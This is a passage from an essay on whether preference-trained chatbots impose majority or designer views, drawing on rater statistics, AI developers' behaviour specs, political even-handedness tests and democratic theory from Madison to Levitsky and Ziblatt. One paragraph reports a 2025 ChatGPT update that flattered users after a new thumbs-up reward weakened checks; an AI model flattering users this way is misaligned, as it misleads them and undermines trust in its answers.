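This doesn't mean the chatbot should have given equal space to every dissenting claim about the virus that spring, since most were false, including the claim that mobile phone masts caused the disease. But the supporters of the airborne view included leading experts on how particles move through air, and among those experts it was hardly a minority view. It looked like one because health authorities gave more weight to the specialists who advised on infection control. Under Wikipedia's test, a minority is significant if it is easy to name prominent supporters. The airborne view would have met that test by July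 at the latest, well before the WHO accepted it.

### Weight among whom?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a city should cap rents, and the answer has room for 300 words of argument. The shares of support below are invented, but economists really are sceptical of rent caps. In a 2012 University of Chicago poll of prominent American economists, 81% disagreed that rent limits had improved the supply and quality of affordable housing, and 2% agreed.

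| Whose support counts | For caps | Against caps | Words for | Words against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 90% | 30 | 270 |
| The public | 60% | 40% | 180 | 120 |
| Raters | 70% | 30% | 210 | 90 |
| Nobody's (equal space) | – | – | 150 | 150 |

The case for caps gets a sentence or two in the first row and most of the answer in the third. Which view is in the minority also changes, since a large majority of economists oppose caps but only a minority of everyone else does. A developer's promise to "represent minority views fairly" is therefore indefinite until the developer names the group whose views it is counting.

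Wikipedia's policy is closest to the first row, and the BBC's "strands of public debate" are closer to the second. Preference training uses the third, but it doesn't divide up the words, because raters choose between whole answers. Strong training then magnifies the majority's preference, as in the earlier 60/40 example. If 70% of raters prefer an answer that argues for caps to one that argues against them, and β is 5, nearly 99% of users get the answer in favour. The other 30% of raters' view, which gets 90 words in the table, then gets almost no space.

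Raters may also like balance for its own sake. Suppose a third candidate answer covers both sides. Forty raters rank the pro-caps answer first and the balanced one second, 30 rank the balanced answer first and the pro-caps one second, and 30 rank the anti-caps answer first and the balanced one second. The balanced answer gets the highest reward because it beats the pro-caps answer 60 to 40 and the anti-caps answer 70 to 30. But these raters are rewarding whatever mixture the candidate happened to contain. If it gave each side 150 words, they have voted for equal space, which an economist would call false balance in the part about how caps affect building.

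It seems best to separate the factual question from the question of values before allotting space. Economists have studied the factual question of whether caps reduce building, and their expertise is a reason to trust the majority view among them. Whether protecting existing tenants is worth having fewer new flats is a question of values, on which an economist has no more authority than a tenant. If the chatbot gives 200 words to the effects, split 10/90 for and against caps, and 100 words to the values, split 60/40, the case for caps gets 20 + 60 = 80 words and the case against gets 220. Word counts are a crude measure, as Banatvala's remark about stopwatches suggests, but to set these splits a developer has to decide whose views to count on each question.

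### The rules AI companies have written

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The February 2025 version includes the rule "Assume an objective point of view", according to Zvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. It tells ChatGPT to describe the significant views on a disputed topic fairly by default, particularly those that reliable sources support, which is close to Wikipedia's standard. This is a "user-level" rule, so a user can set it aside by asking for a one-sided essay. Another rule tells the model to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Zvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* records that the first version, from 2024, also included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind".

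Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), mentioned in the first section. It asks Claude to give balanced information where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, but to avoid false balance and speak plainly where the evidence is clear, as it is about the shape of the Earth. In a 2026 statement on elections, Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor".

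The standards of equal depth and due weight give similar results for two large parties with about half the voters each, but they conflict when few people or few experts hold a view. The constitution's warning about false balance limits this conflict on factual questions. It doesn't settle how much depth Claude should give to the views of a small party, or of a religious group whose position on schooling matches neither main party's.

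### What the even-handedness tests measure

*Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude's Political Even-Handedness* describes a test of political even-handedness that Anthropic published in November 2025. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. One prompt in a pair might request an essay supporting the Democrats' approach to healthcare, and the other an essay supporting the Republicans'. A Claude model then judges whether the tested model complied equally readily with both requests and gave equally thorough, well-supported answers.

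Two Claude models scored 94% and 95%, compared with 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4, according to *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness*. Llama's score means that roughly 460 of its 1,350 pairs were uneven. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 did about as well as Claude. All of these models are now old.

The test also recorded how often an answer acknowledged opposing views, and these figures were much lower, at 46% for one of the Claude models and 28% for the other. A model can score as even-handed by writing two equally one-sided essays. That is reasonable when the user has asked for an essay on one side, but it makes a score of 95% weak evidence of how much space a minority view gets in any single answer. The test also has only two sides, so a model could score 100% by treating Democrats and Republicans identically and never mentioning anyone else.

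Anthropic also counted refusals separately, which addresses the weakness that helped end the Fairness Doctrine. A model that declined every political request would be perfectly symmetrical but useless.

OpenAI took a different approach in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025). It wrote about 500 prompts by wording each of 100 topics in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI judge then checked the answers for five faults, including giving the model's own political opinions, refusing without good reason and covering only one side of a question that has several. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias. But most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics. If one in 100 were political, up to 1% of those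 could be biased.

### US rules for models the government buys

The US government now also sets requirements for the language models that federal agencies buy. They appear in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the Office of Management and Budget that carries out President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*.

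The memorandum contains two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

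Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for its own contracts. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, technical summaries of the model, user guidance and a way to report violations. An agency may also ask for the results of bias tests, and Vought gives pairs of political prompts as an example, but there is no pass mark. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. The rules don't bind national security systems, and they expire in December 2027 unless the office extends them.

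The neutrality principle covers only bias that is encoded "intentionally", so it forbids a developer from telling its model to favour one party. It doesn't clearly apply if the model picks up the same slant because most raters happened to share it, since nobody encoded that slant on purpose. A minority that loses when raters' votes are pooled could complain only under the truth-seeking principle, and only about facts.

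A government elected by a majority is also not well placed to judge neutrality. The order's title names one side's ideology, and no independent body decides what counts as a dogma. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's publicity about even-handedness to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". This suggests that companies have a reason to measure the kind of neutrality their largest customers care about, though that doesn't make the test bad.

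### Can a written rule override what raters reward?

A written rule can override raters if the developer turns it into a reward and makes that reward large enough. Suppose 70% of raters prefer an answer that argues for rent caps to one that divides its space as a due-weight rule requires. The one-sided answer then leads by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If an AI judge adds a bonus to the answer that follows the rule, the outcome depends on the size of the bonus (with β = 5 again, and an old model that gave both answers equally often):

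| Bonus for following the rule | Users who get the one-sided answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% |
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 0.85 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.3% |

A weak bonus barely helps, and a slightly stronger one reverses the result. An outsider can't tell from the text of a rule which row applies.

Anthropic uses its constitution to generate training data and rank responses, Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. The company also rewards the model directly for chosen traits. One of these, quoted in the article on Claude's "wokeness", is to answer so that nobody could "identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Claude's high scores are consistent with such rewards working, but Gemini and Grok scored just as high, and Anthropic's test can't show which part of any model's training was responsible.

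A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT so agreeable that OpenAI withdrew it within days, even though the company's Model Spec already included a rule against flattering users. The rule hadn't changed, but OpenAI explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Earlier that year, OpenAI had measured how well its models followed the Spec on a set of difficult prompts, and reported significant improvement with "significant room for growth".

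Wikipedia's editors have argued over the same difficulty. *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (Risker, 2026) presents a proposed standard for all Wikipedias, under which editors could not override neutrality even by consensus. An editor replied in the comments that building consensus often ends in a vote, and that different Wikipedias vote differently. Even under such a standard, people would still have to decide what neutrality means in a given article.

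For a chatbot, an AI judge usually decides how much space a minority view gets. It does this thousands of times a day, with no equivalent of Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors can dispute the decision. To apply due weight to rent caps, the judge has to estimate how many economists oppose them, and neither the Model Spec nor the constitution contains that number. Its estimate comes from its training, which may have included the same raters. On important subjects, a company could reduce the risk of a wrong estimate by giving the judge surveys of experts and of the public, and publishing the ones it used. A group that thinks it has been undercounted could then at least dispute the figures.

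## Is the majority the right thing to fear?

Minorities can dominate people too, and several critics think Madison and his successors worried about the wrong group. They point out that rules meant to restrain majorities have often protected slaveholders, the rich and parties that lost elections. The same doubt arises about chatbots, because a company's staff and a fairly small group of raters decide how a chatbot should answer. Nobody elected them, and they may sometimes overrule most of the public.

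### Dahl's objection to Madison

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory, Expanded Edition* (2013, first published in 1956), Dahl analyzes Madison's argument step by step. In *Federalist* 47, Madison defined tyranny as the accumulation of all legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands, "whether of one, a few, or many". Dahl thinks this leaves out the harm that makes concentrated power bad, severe violations of people's rights, so he defines tyranny as any severe deprivation of a natural right. Under both definitions, tyranny doesn't depend on the size of the ruling group.

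Madison's reasons for expecting tyranny also apply to minorities. He cited examples from Greece and Rome, and he assumed, like many politicians of his day, that people want power over others and will use it unless something stops them. If so, a few landowners are as dangerous as a popular assembly. Yet Dahl finds little anxiety about minorities in the *Federalist Papers* or at the Constitutional Convention. The framers feared the legislature, where they expected the majority to be strong, much more than the executive, which they expected to side with people of wealth and status.

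Dahl also complains that nobody specified which rights were natural, or how far a government could limit them before it became tyrannical. Madison's contemporaries agreed at least that limiting a natural right without a person's consent was severe enough to count as tyranny. By that standard, if property is a natural right, a landowner who is outvoted on a tax can claim to be a victim of tyranny, and so can a slaveholder who is outvoted on slavery.

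According to a summary of the book, Democracy Paradox's *Robert A. Dahl* (2019), Dahl thought the minorities protected by the American system were too often "simply the rich and powerful". The Supreme Court, which many people regard as the guardian of minorities, ruled in the Dred Scott case of 1857 that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories. A court's power to block laws that take rights away also lets it block laws that grant them, so when existing laws are unjust, a veto helps the people who benefit from them.

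### Why a higher threshold can hurt a minority

McGann (2002), in *The tyranny of the super majority*, argues that requiring more than a simple majority often leaves the outvoted less protected, even though it seems an obvious way to protect them. In one of his examples, eight voters form three groups. Groups A and B have three voters each, and group C has two. Under simple majority rule, a proposal needs five votes, so any two groups can pass one.

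Suppose groups A, B and C are dividing a budget of 100, and A and B agree to take 50 each. C can offer A 70 and keep 30, and A and C together have the five votes they need. B can then make a better offer to one of them. Since any group that gets nothing can break up the winning coalition, the others have a reason to include it from the start.

If a proposal needs six votes, A and B are the only pair that can pass it, so C's offer to A is worthless and the higher threshold has left the smallest group powerless. If a proposal needs seven votes, all three groups have to agree, so the existing division stays unless every group gains from changing it. C can then block a change for the worse, but if it started with nothing, it will probably stay that way.

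McGann proves a more general result. Suppose you have to choose a voting rule without knowing what you will want or what the existing policy will be. You could be stuck with an outcome that no coalition you joined could overturn. Requiring a larger majority never makes the worst such outcome better and may make it worse. So a cautious person should choose simple majority rule.

The argument depends on majorities being able to shift. If 60% of voters are determined to exclude the other 40% no matter what they are offered, the minority stays excluded. The Black voters in Arkansas whom Guinier discusses faced something close to this. McGann's best examples are countries such as Sweden and the Netherlands, where several parties share seats in proportion to their votes and disagree about more than one issue. He also finds it ironic that Guinier supported higher thresholds, since US senators had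 used one, the filibuster, to obstruct civil rights laws.

Raters have none of the protection that McGann describes, because they can't bargain. A rater who cares a great deal about religious answers can't trade support for someone else's preference about humour to get support on religion. Higher thresholds affect raters much as he predicts, though. If a developer trains only on comparisons where nearly all raters agree, the model mostly keeps its earlier behaviour on everything else. Ali and colleagues found that training only on unanimous ratings did little to reduce toxicity.

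### Waldron's two questions

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends majority decisions, even about rights. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) imagines a citizen who disagrees with a decision about rights. She asks why these particular people got to decide, and why they didn't give more weight to views like hers. A legislature can answer that she had an equal vote in choosing its members, and that counting the members' votes equally gives each opinion as much weight as is fair to the others. A supreme court can't answer as easily, because its nine judges also decide by majority vote but she had no equal say in choosing them.

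Waldron thinks people use "tyranny of the majority" too loosely, and he separates two kinds of minority. The *decisional minority* is whoever loses a vote, and the *topical minority* is the group whose rights are at stake. Suppose a legislature votes on whether a small religious group may use a banned drug in its ceremonies. A legislator from outside the group who votes for the exemption and loses is in the decisional minority, but nobody has tyrannised him. The worshippers are the topical minority, but a vote against them isn't necessarily tyranny either, because they may be wrong about what rights they have.

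Waldron thinks the phrase "tyranny of the majority" fits best when the people who are outvoted are also the people whose rights the decision actually violates. He gives the example of white legislators outvoting Black legislators to keep white privilege. He also argues that a wrong decision by a majority is a little less tyrannical than the same decision by a few, since it at least let everyone take part as an equal.

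His argument assumes a society with fair elections in which most people care about one another's rights, and he admits that majority tyranny can happen elsewhere. That is a big concession, because the writers who feared majorities doubted that most people would care enough.

Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, replies that courts can be useful even if they are no better than legislatures at judging rights. If either body can veto a law that might violate rights, fewer bad laws get through. If each misses 20% of bad laws and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 4%. But if each also wrongly objects to 10% of harmless laws, together they block 19%. Two vetoes are worth having if a bad law usually does more damage than the loss of a good one. Dahl's history gives reason for caution, because American courts struck down some laws that would have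 protected people, such as early limits on child labour.

### Calhoun's veto for slaveholders

John C. Calhoun of South Carolina, a US vice president and later a senator, wanted each major interest in the country to have a veto. He called their joint consent a *concurrent majority*, as opposed to a numerical majority, which counts only individual votes. Like Madison, he expected the larger side to use taxes to enrich itself. Calhoun thought a written constitution couldn't prevent this, because the larger side would also control how officials interpreted it.

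John C. Calhoun argued that a veto would force opposing sides to compromise, much as jurors do when their verdict must be unanimous. He even praised the rule that let any single member of the old Polish assembly veto a measure, which John Adams had blamed for ruining Poland.

Calhoun most wanted to protect slavery. Enslaved people made up about 58% of South Carolina's population in 1850, but they had no vote and would have had no veto under his scheme. Slaveholders feared being outvoted as a minority in the nation, while in South Carolina they ruled over an enslaved majority. Calhoun's scheme would have protected them from the national majority and so helped them keep that rule.

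This doesn't discredit every minority veto. Since 1998, some decisions in Northern Ireland's assembly have needed support from both unionists and nationalists, partly because unionists had governed alone for decades. But Calhoun's case shows that someone has to decide which groups get a veto, and that groups that already have power are the most likely to get one.

### Madison defends majority government

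In 1832 South Carolina declared federal tariffs void within its borders. The theory behind this alarmed Madison, by then in his eighties. In an 1833 letter, collected in *The Writings, vol. 9*, he attacked the "new doctrine" that majority government is the most oppressive kind.

Calhoun's supporters said that a majority couldn't be trusted in a country with such different interests. Madison replied that those differences exist everywhere. Virginia alone had tobacco and wheat districts, and places that needed canals and places that didn't. It would soon have manufacturers as well as farmers. If conflicting interests made majority rule intolerable in the Union, they would make it intolerable in Virginia too, and splitting Virginia up would only produce smaller places with the same problem. Anyone who rejected majorities altogether either had to believe that a ruling minority "would feel less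 of the bias of interest", which Madison thought absurd, or needed a ruler strong enough to overpower both sides.

Madison admitted that the Constitution could put a minority of the people in charge, since it didn't weight everyone's vote equally. He thought such a minority could become oppressive, but that a popular majority with a just cause would usually restrain it through public opinion, unless the minority had the army on its side.

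Scholars disagree about whether Madison had changed his mind about majority rule. Levine, in *James Madison in favor of majority rule*, thinks that decades of experience in office had made him more favorable to it. Federman (2017), in *On Madison's Majoritarianism*, thinks he was repeating what he had written in 1787 and 1788, partly to answer Calhoun. Federman's reading seems more accurate. *Federalist* 10 already relied on a large country rather than a minority veto, and Carey points out that it doesn't mention any constitutional body as a barrier to unjust majorities. Madison's emphasis did change, because in 1787 he was arguing against oppressive state legislatures and in 1833 against a minority that wanted to overrule Congress.

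The letter shares Calhoun's fault of not counting enslaved people as one of the interests. Madison, who owned slaves himself, mentions slavery as something that divided eastern from western Virginia and the South from the North.

### Levitsky and Ziblatt on minority rule

*Tyranny of the Minority* (2023), by the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt, applies the critics' case to the present-day United States. In a passage that appears in Harvard Magazine's *Democracy Endangered* (2024), they call minority rule "the more imminent threat". They argue that American majorities often can't win power, and often can't govern when they do. Every state has two senators, for example, so a resident of Wyoming has about 68 times as much weight in the Senate as a resident of California. The filibuster lets 41 of the 100 senators block most bills.

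Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025), in *When Should the Majority Rule?*, say that civil liberties and the rules that keep elections fair should be beyond a majority's reach. Their examples include Juan Perón, who won Argentina's presidency legitimately in 1946 and whose majority in Congress then made it a crime to "disrespect" the government. But they think majorities should decide who governs and which ordinary laws pass. In Thailand in 2023, a coalition with 312 of the 500 elected seats couldn't choose the prime minister, because 250 senators appointed by the military also voted.

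The political scientist Barry Weingast defends some protection for powerful minorities on practical grounds. If they have too much to lose from an election, they may overthrow democracy, as Chilean landowners helped to do in 1973. Levitsky and Ziblatt accept that such protections can help a dictatorship end peacefully, but doubt that established democracies need them. Norway gradually abolished its indirect elections, its extra seats for rural areas and its upper house, and is still one of the world's freest countries. But Norway is also rich and fairly equal, which Levitsky and Ziblatt admit lowers the stakes, so we may not learn much from it about poorer or more divided countries.

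The Washington Free Beacon's review of the book, *Is More Democracy Always Better?*, points out that Madison considered majority faction the foremost danger, and says that by minority faction Levitsky and Ziblatt mean the Republican Party. Persuasion's *Tyranny of the Minority* objects that they turned a critique of politics into a critique of the Constitution. The New Republic was more sympathetic but thought reform would be very hard. Most changes to the Constitution need the consent of three quarters of the states, including many that benefit from the present rules.

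In *What Institutions Truly Subvert Democracy?*, Meyer-Resende argues that majority rule isn't the core of democracy. He would judge a country by whether it has strong rights, the rule of law and free elections that confer real power, and he thinks a federal upper house can meet that standard. In *Guarding Against Minority Rule*, Levitsky and Ziblatt (2026) reply that they never endorsed strict majority rule, and that they object to institutions that let a partisan minority repeatedly thwart or govern the majority.

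The 2024 election complicated their case. Donald Trump won more votes than any other candidate, though slightly less than half of the total, and the Republicans won both houses of Congress. The Electoral College didn't overrule the voters that time. Levitsky and Ziblatt now put more weight on elections in which the largest party takes all the power without a majority, as when India's ruling party won most of the seats in 2014 with 31% of the vote. This worry is reasonable, but it differs from the worry that the loser of the popular vote will take office.

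### What survives of the older fear

Defenders of the classical argument can accept most of this. Dahl is right that tyranny doesn't depend on numbers, but Madison also used "faction" for minorities. By his definition, slaveholders were a faction because their shared aim violated other people's rights, even when they felt outnumbered. Calhoun's theory has no such test, since it protects an interest whatever its aims.

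A majority is also harder to remove. Voters can vote out a ruling minority if elections are fair, and Madison thought public opinion would restrain it in the meantime. A minority facing a hostile majority can't rely on elections or public opinion. This is a better reason to single out majorities than any claim that they behave worse.

The critics also write almost entirely about constitutions. Repealing the filibuster would not help Tocqueville's dissenter, whose neighbours won't be seen with him, or a user who never hears a view because a chatbot has stopped mentioning it. The critics' arguments are strongest on formal domination and have much less to do with conformity pressure or erasure.

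### Who rules a preference-trained chatbot?

Waldron's citizen could ask an AI company her two questions: why do these people decide how the chatbot answers, and why didn't views like hers count for more? The company can't reply that she had a vote, because its staff write the guidelines, choose and check the raters, and pick the models that write the candidate answers.

Screening can turn a minority of the public into a majority of raters. Suppose 40% of applicants share the staff's taste for plain answers and 60% prefer tact. The company tests them and hires those who mostly agree with its own choices, so 80% of those who like plain answers pass, as do 20% of those who prefer tact. Of every 100 applicants, it hires 32 from the first group and 12 from the second. The raters therefore favour plain answers by 73% to 27%. With strong training (β = 5), the chatbot gives plain answers about 99%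 of the time. An outside observer who saw only the raters' votes would call this majority rule, although most applicants preferred tact.

If the raters are the company's deputies, as Coyne puts it, the company may have intended this. But then the designers rule, using the raters' majority as their means.

There is some evidence that models have expressed values much of the public doesn't share. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion poll questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off people. One OpenAI model gave a probability of more than 99% to approving of President Biden, while the country was divided. The researchers noted that the shift roughly matched the demographics OpenAI had reported for InstructGPT's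 contractors, many of whom were young and had degrees.

In a 2025 study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge how 24 models answered 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people thought that nearly all the models leaned left, and many Democrats agreed. People can notice a slant and still like the answer, so this doesn't prove that most of them objected. Both studies tested models that are now old. Zhang and colleagues' international survey had a similar result, in that the leading models' values varied much less than people's.

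None of this establishes what caused the slant. It could come from raters, guidelines or the text that models learn from before anyone rates their answers. In 2024 Fulay and colleagues trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, and the models still leaned left on political questions, although no rater had chosen that lean and presumably no designer had intended it.

### The case for letting designers overrule the public

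Developers' discretion can protect people from popular prejudice. In a 2019 Pew survey, only 7% of Nigerians said that society should accept homosexuality. If a company trained a chatbot to follow the majority view in a representative sample of Nigerian raters, a gay teenager in Lagos who asked it for advice might be told that he was wicked. A company that refused to train the model this way would be overruling a very large majority, but refusing seems right.

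Levitsky and Ziblatt's division suggests where this defence applies. Designers have a good case for overruling majorities to protect basic rights, as a court might, but a weaker one on ordinary matters, such as whether advice should be blunt or which side of a tax debate sounds more reasonable. Designers who settle those questions too resemble Thailand's appointed senators more than a court.

Even where the defence is good, a company lacks much of what makes a court tolerable. Elected politicians usually choose the judges, who have to publish their reasons, and people can appeal their decisions. A company can change its guidelines overnight for commercial reasons, so the people it protects this year may lose that protection next year. Technical protections for minorities don't remove this power. With MaxMin-RLHF, for instance, the developer still decides how many groups there are.

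Users do have some influence. When OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many people complained that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. This looks like Madison's idea of public opinion restraining a ruling minority, although nobody showed that the people complaining were a majority. They were attached to the product and complained loudly, whereas a group that merely finds the chatbot's answers a bit alien is less likely to organise.

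### How to tell who rules

An outsider could learn a lot by comparing, on the same question, the public's preferences in a representative survey, the raters' preferences, the instructions in the guidelines and the trained model's behavior. The table uses invented figures for plain and tactful advice.

| Public | Raters | Guidelines | Trained model | Who probably rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% prefer plain | 70% prefer plain | No rule | 99% plain | The majority |
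| 70% prefer tact | 70% prefer plain | No rule | 99% plain | The raters |
| 70% prefer tact | 70% prefer tact | Be plain | 99% plain | The designers |
| 70% prefer tact | 70% prefer tact | No rule | 99% plain | Nobody on purpose: the earlier model or its candidate answers |

If all four agree, the comparison can't separate the explanations. If only the raters differ from the public, the result is also ambiguous, because the staff may have screened out everyone who disagreed with them. Comparing the applicants the company hired with those it rejected would settle that, as would a record of how often staff corrected raters' choices and in which direction.

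A stronger test is to change one thing and retrain. Suppose 60% of raters prefer plain answers, and the chatbot gives plain answers 88% of the time. A researcher could draw a new pool from the same people in which only 40% prefer plain answers. If the raters' majority determines the chatbot's style, plain answers should fall to about 12%. If the share hardly changes, something else is responsible, and the researcher can then change the guidelines or the candidate answers instead.

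The researcher would need to choose the questions with some care, because a model that disagrees with most people about a fact they have wrong isn't dominating anyone. A single mismatch on a matter of taste doesn't mean much either. The researcher would need to ask many questions to see whether the same people keep losing and, following Waldron, whether they lose on their own rights and interests or only on their opinions about other people's.

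### Studies that ran part of the test

In *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI compared the public's views with its own guidelines, the Model Spec. More than 1,000 people from various countries ranked possible answers to prompts that involved values, and an AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The rankings mostly matched. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some of its rules, but it kept its limits on political messages aimed at particular groups because it worried about large-scale manipulation.

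The broad agreement is evidence that designers are not imposing eccentric values, at least on paper. But people ranked answers that OpenAI had generated, an OpenAI model interpreted the Spec, and OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on, so the public's role was advisory. OpenAI's limits on political targeting may well be wise, but they are also a clear case of designers overruling participants.

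Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had earlier tried changing the guidelines themselves. In 2023, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. The resulting constitution shared only about half of its ideas with the one Anthropic's staff had written, and emphasized objectivity more. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes, but the two models expressed similar political opinions.

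That last result suggests that the staff's written principles were not the main source of the model's politics. The designers may still have influenced its politics, since the same researchers edited the public's proposals and ran the training. The experiment by Ali and colleagues is more direct evidence of designers' influence, because the method of combining ratings mattered more than the raters' gender.

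None of these studies measured the public, a company's working raters, its guidelines and its released model on the same questions. Outsiders can survey the public and question the model, and some companies publish their guidelines, but the raters' choices are missing. A company could release those choices for a few hundred disputed questions, with names removed, along with the instructions the raters were following.
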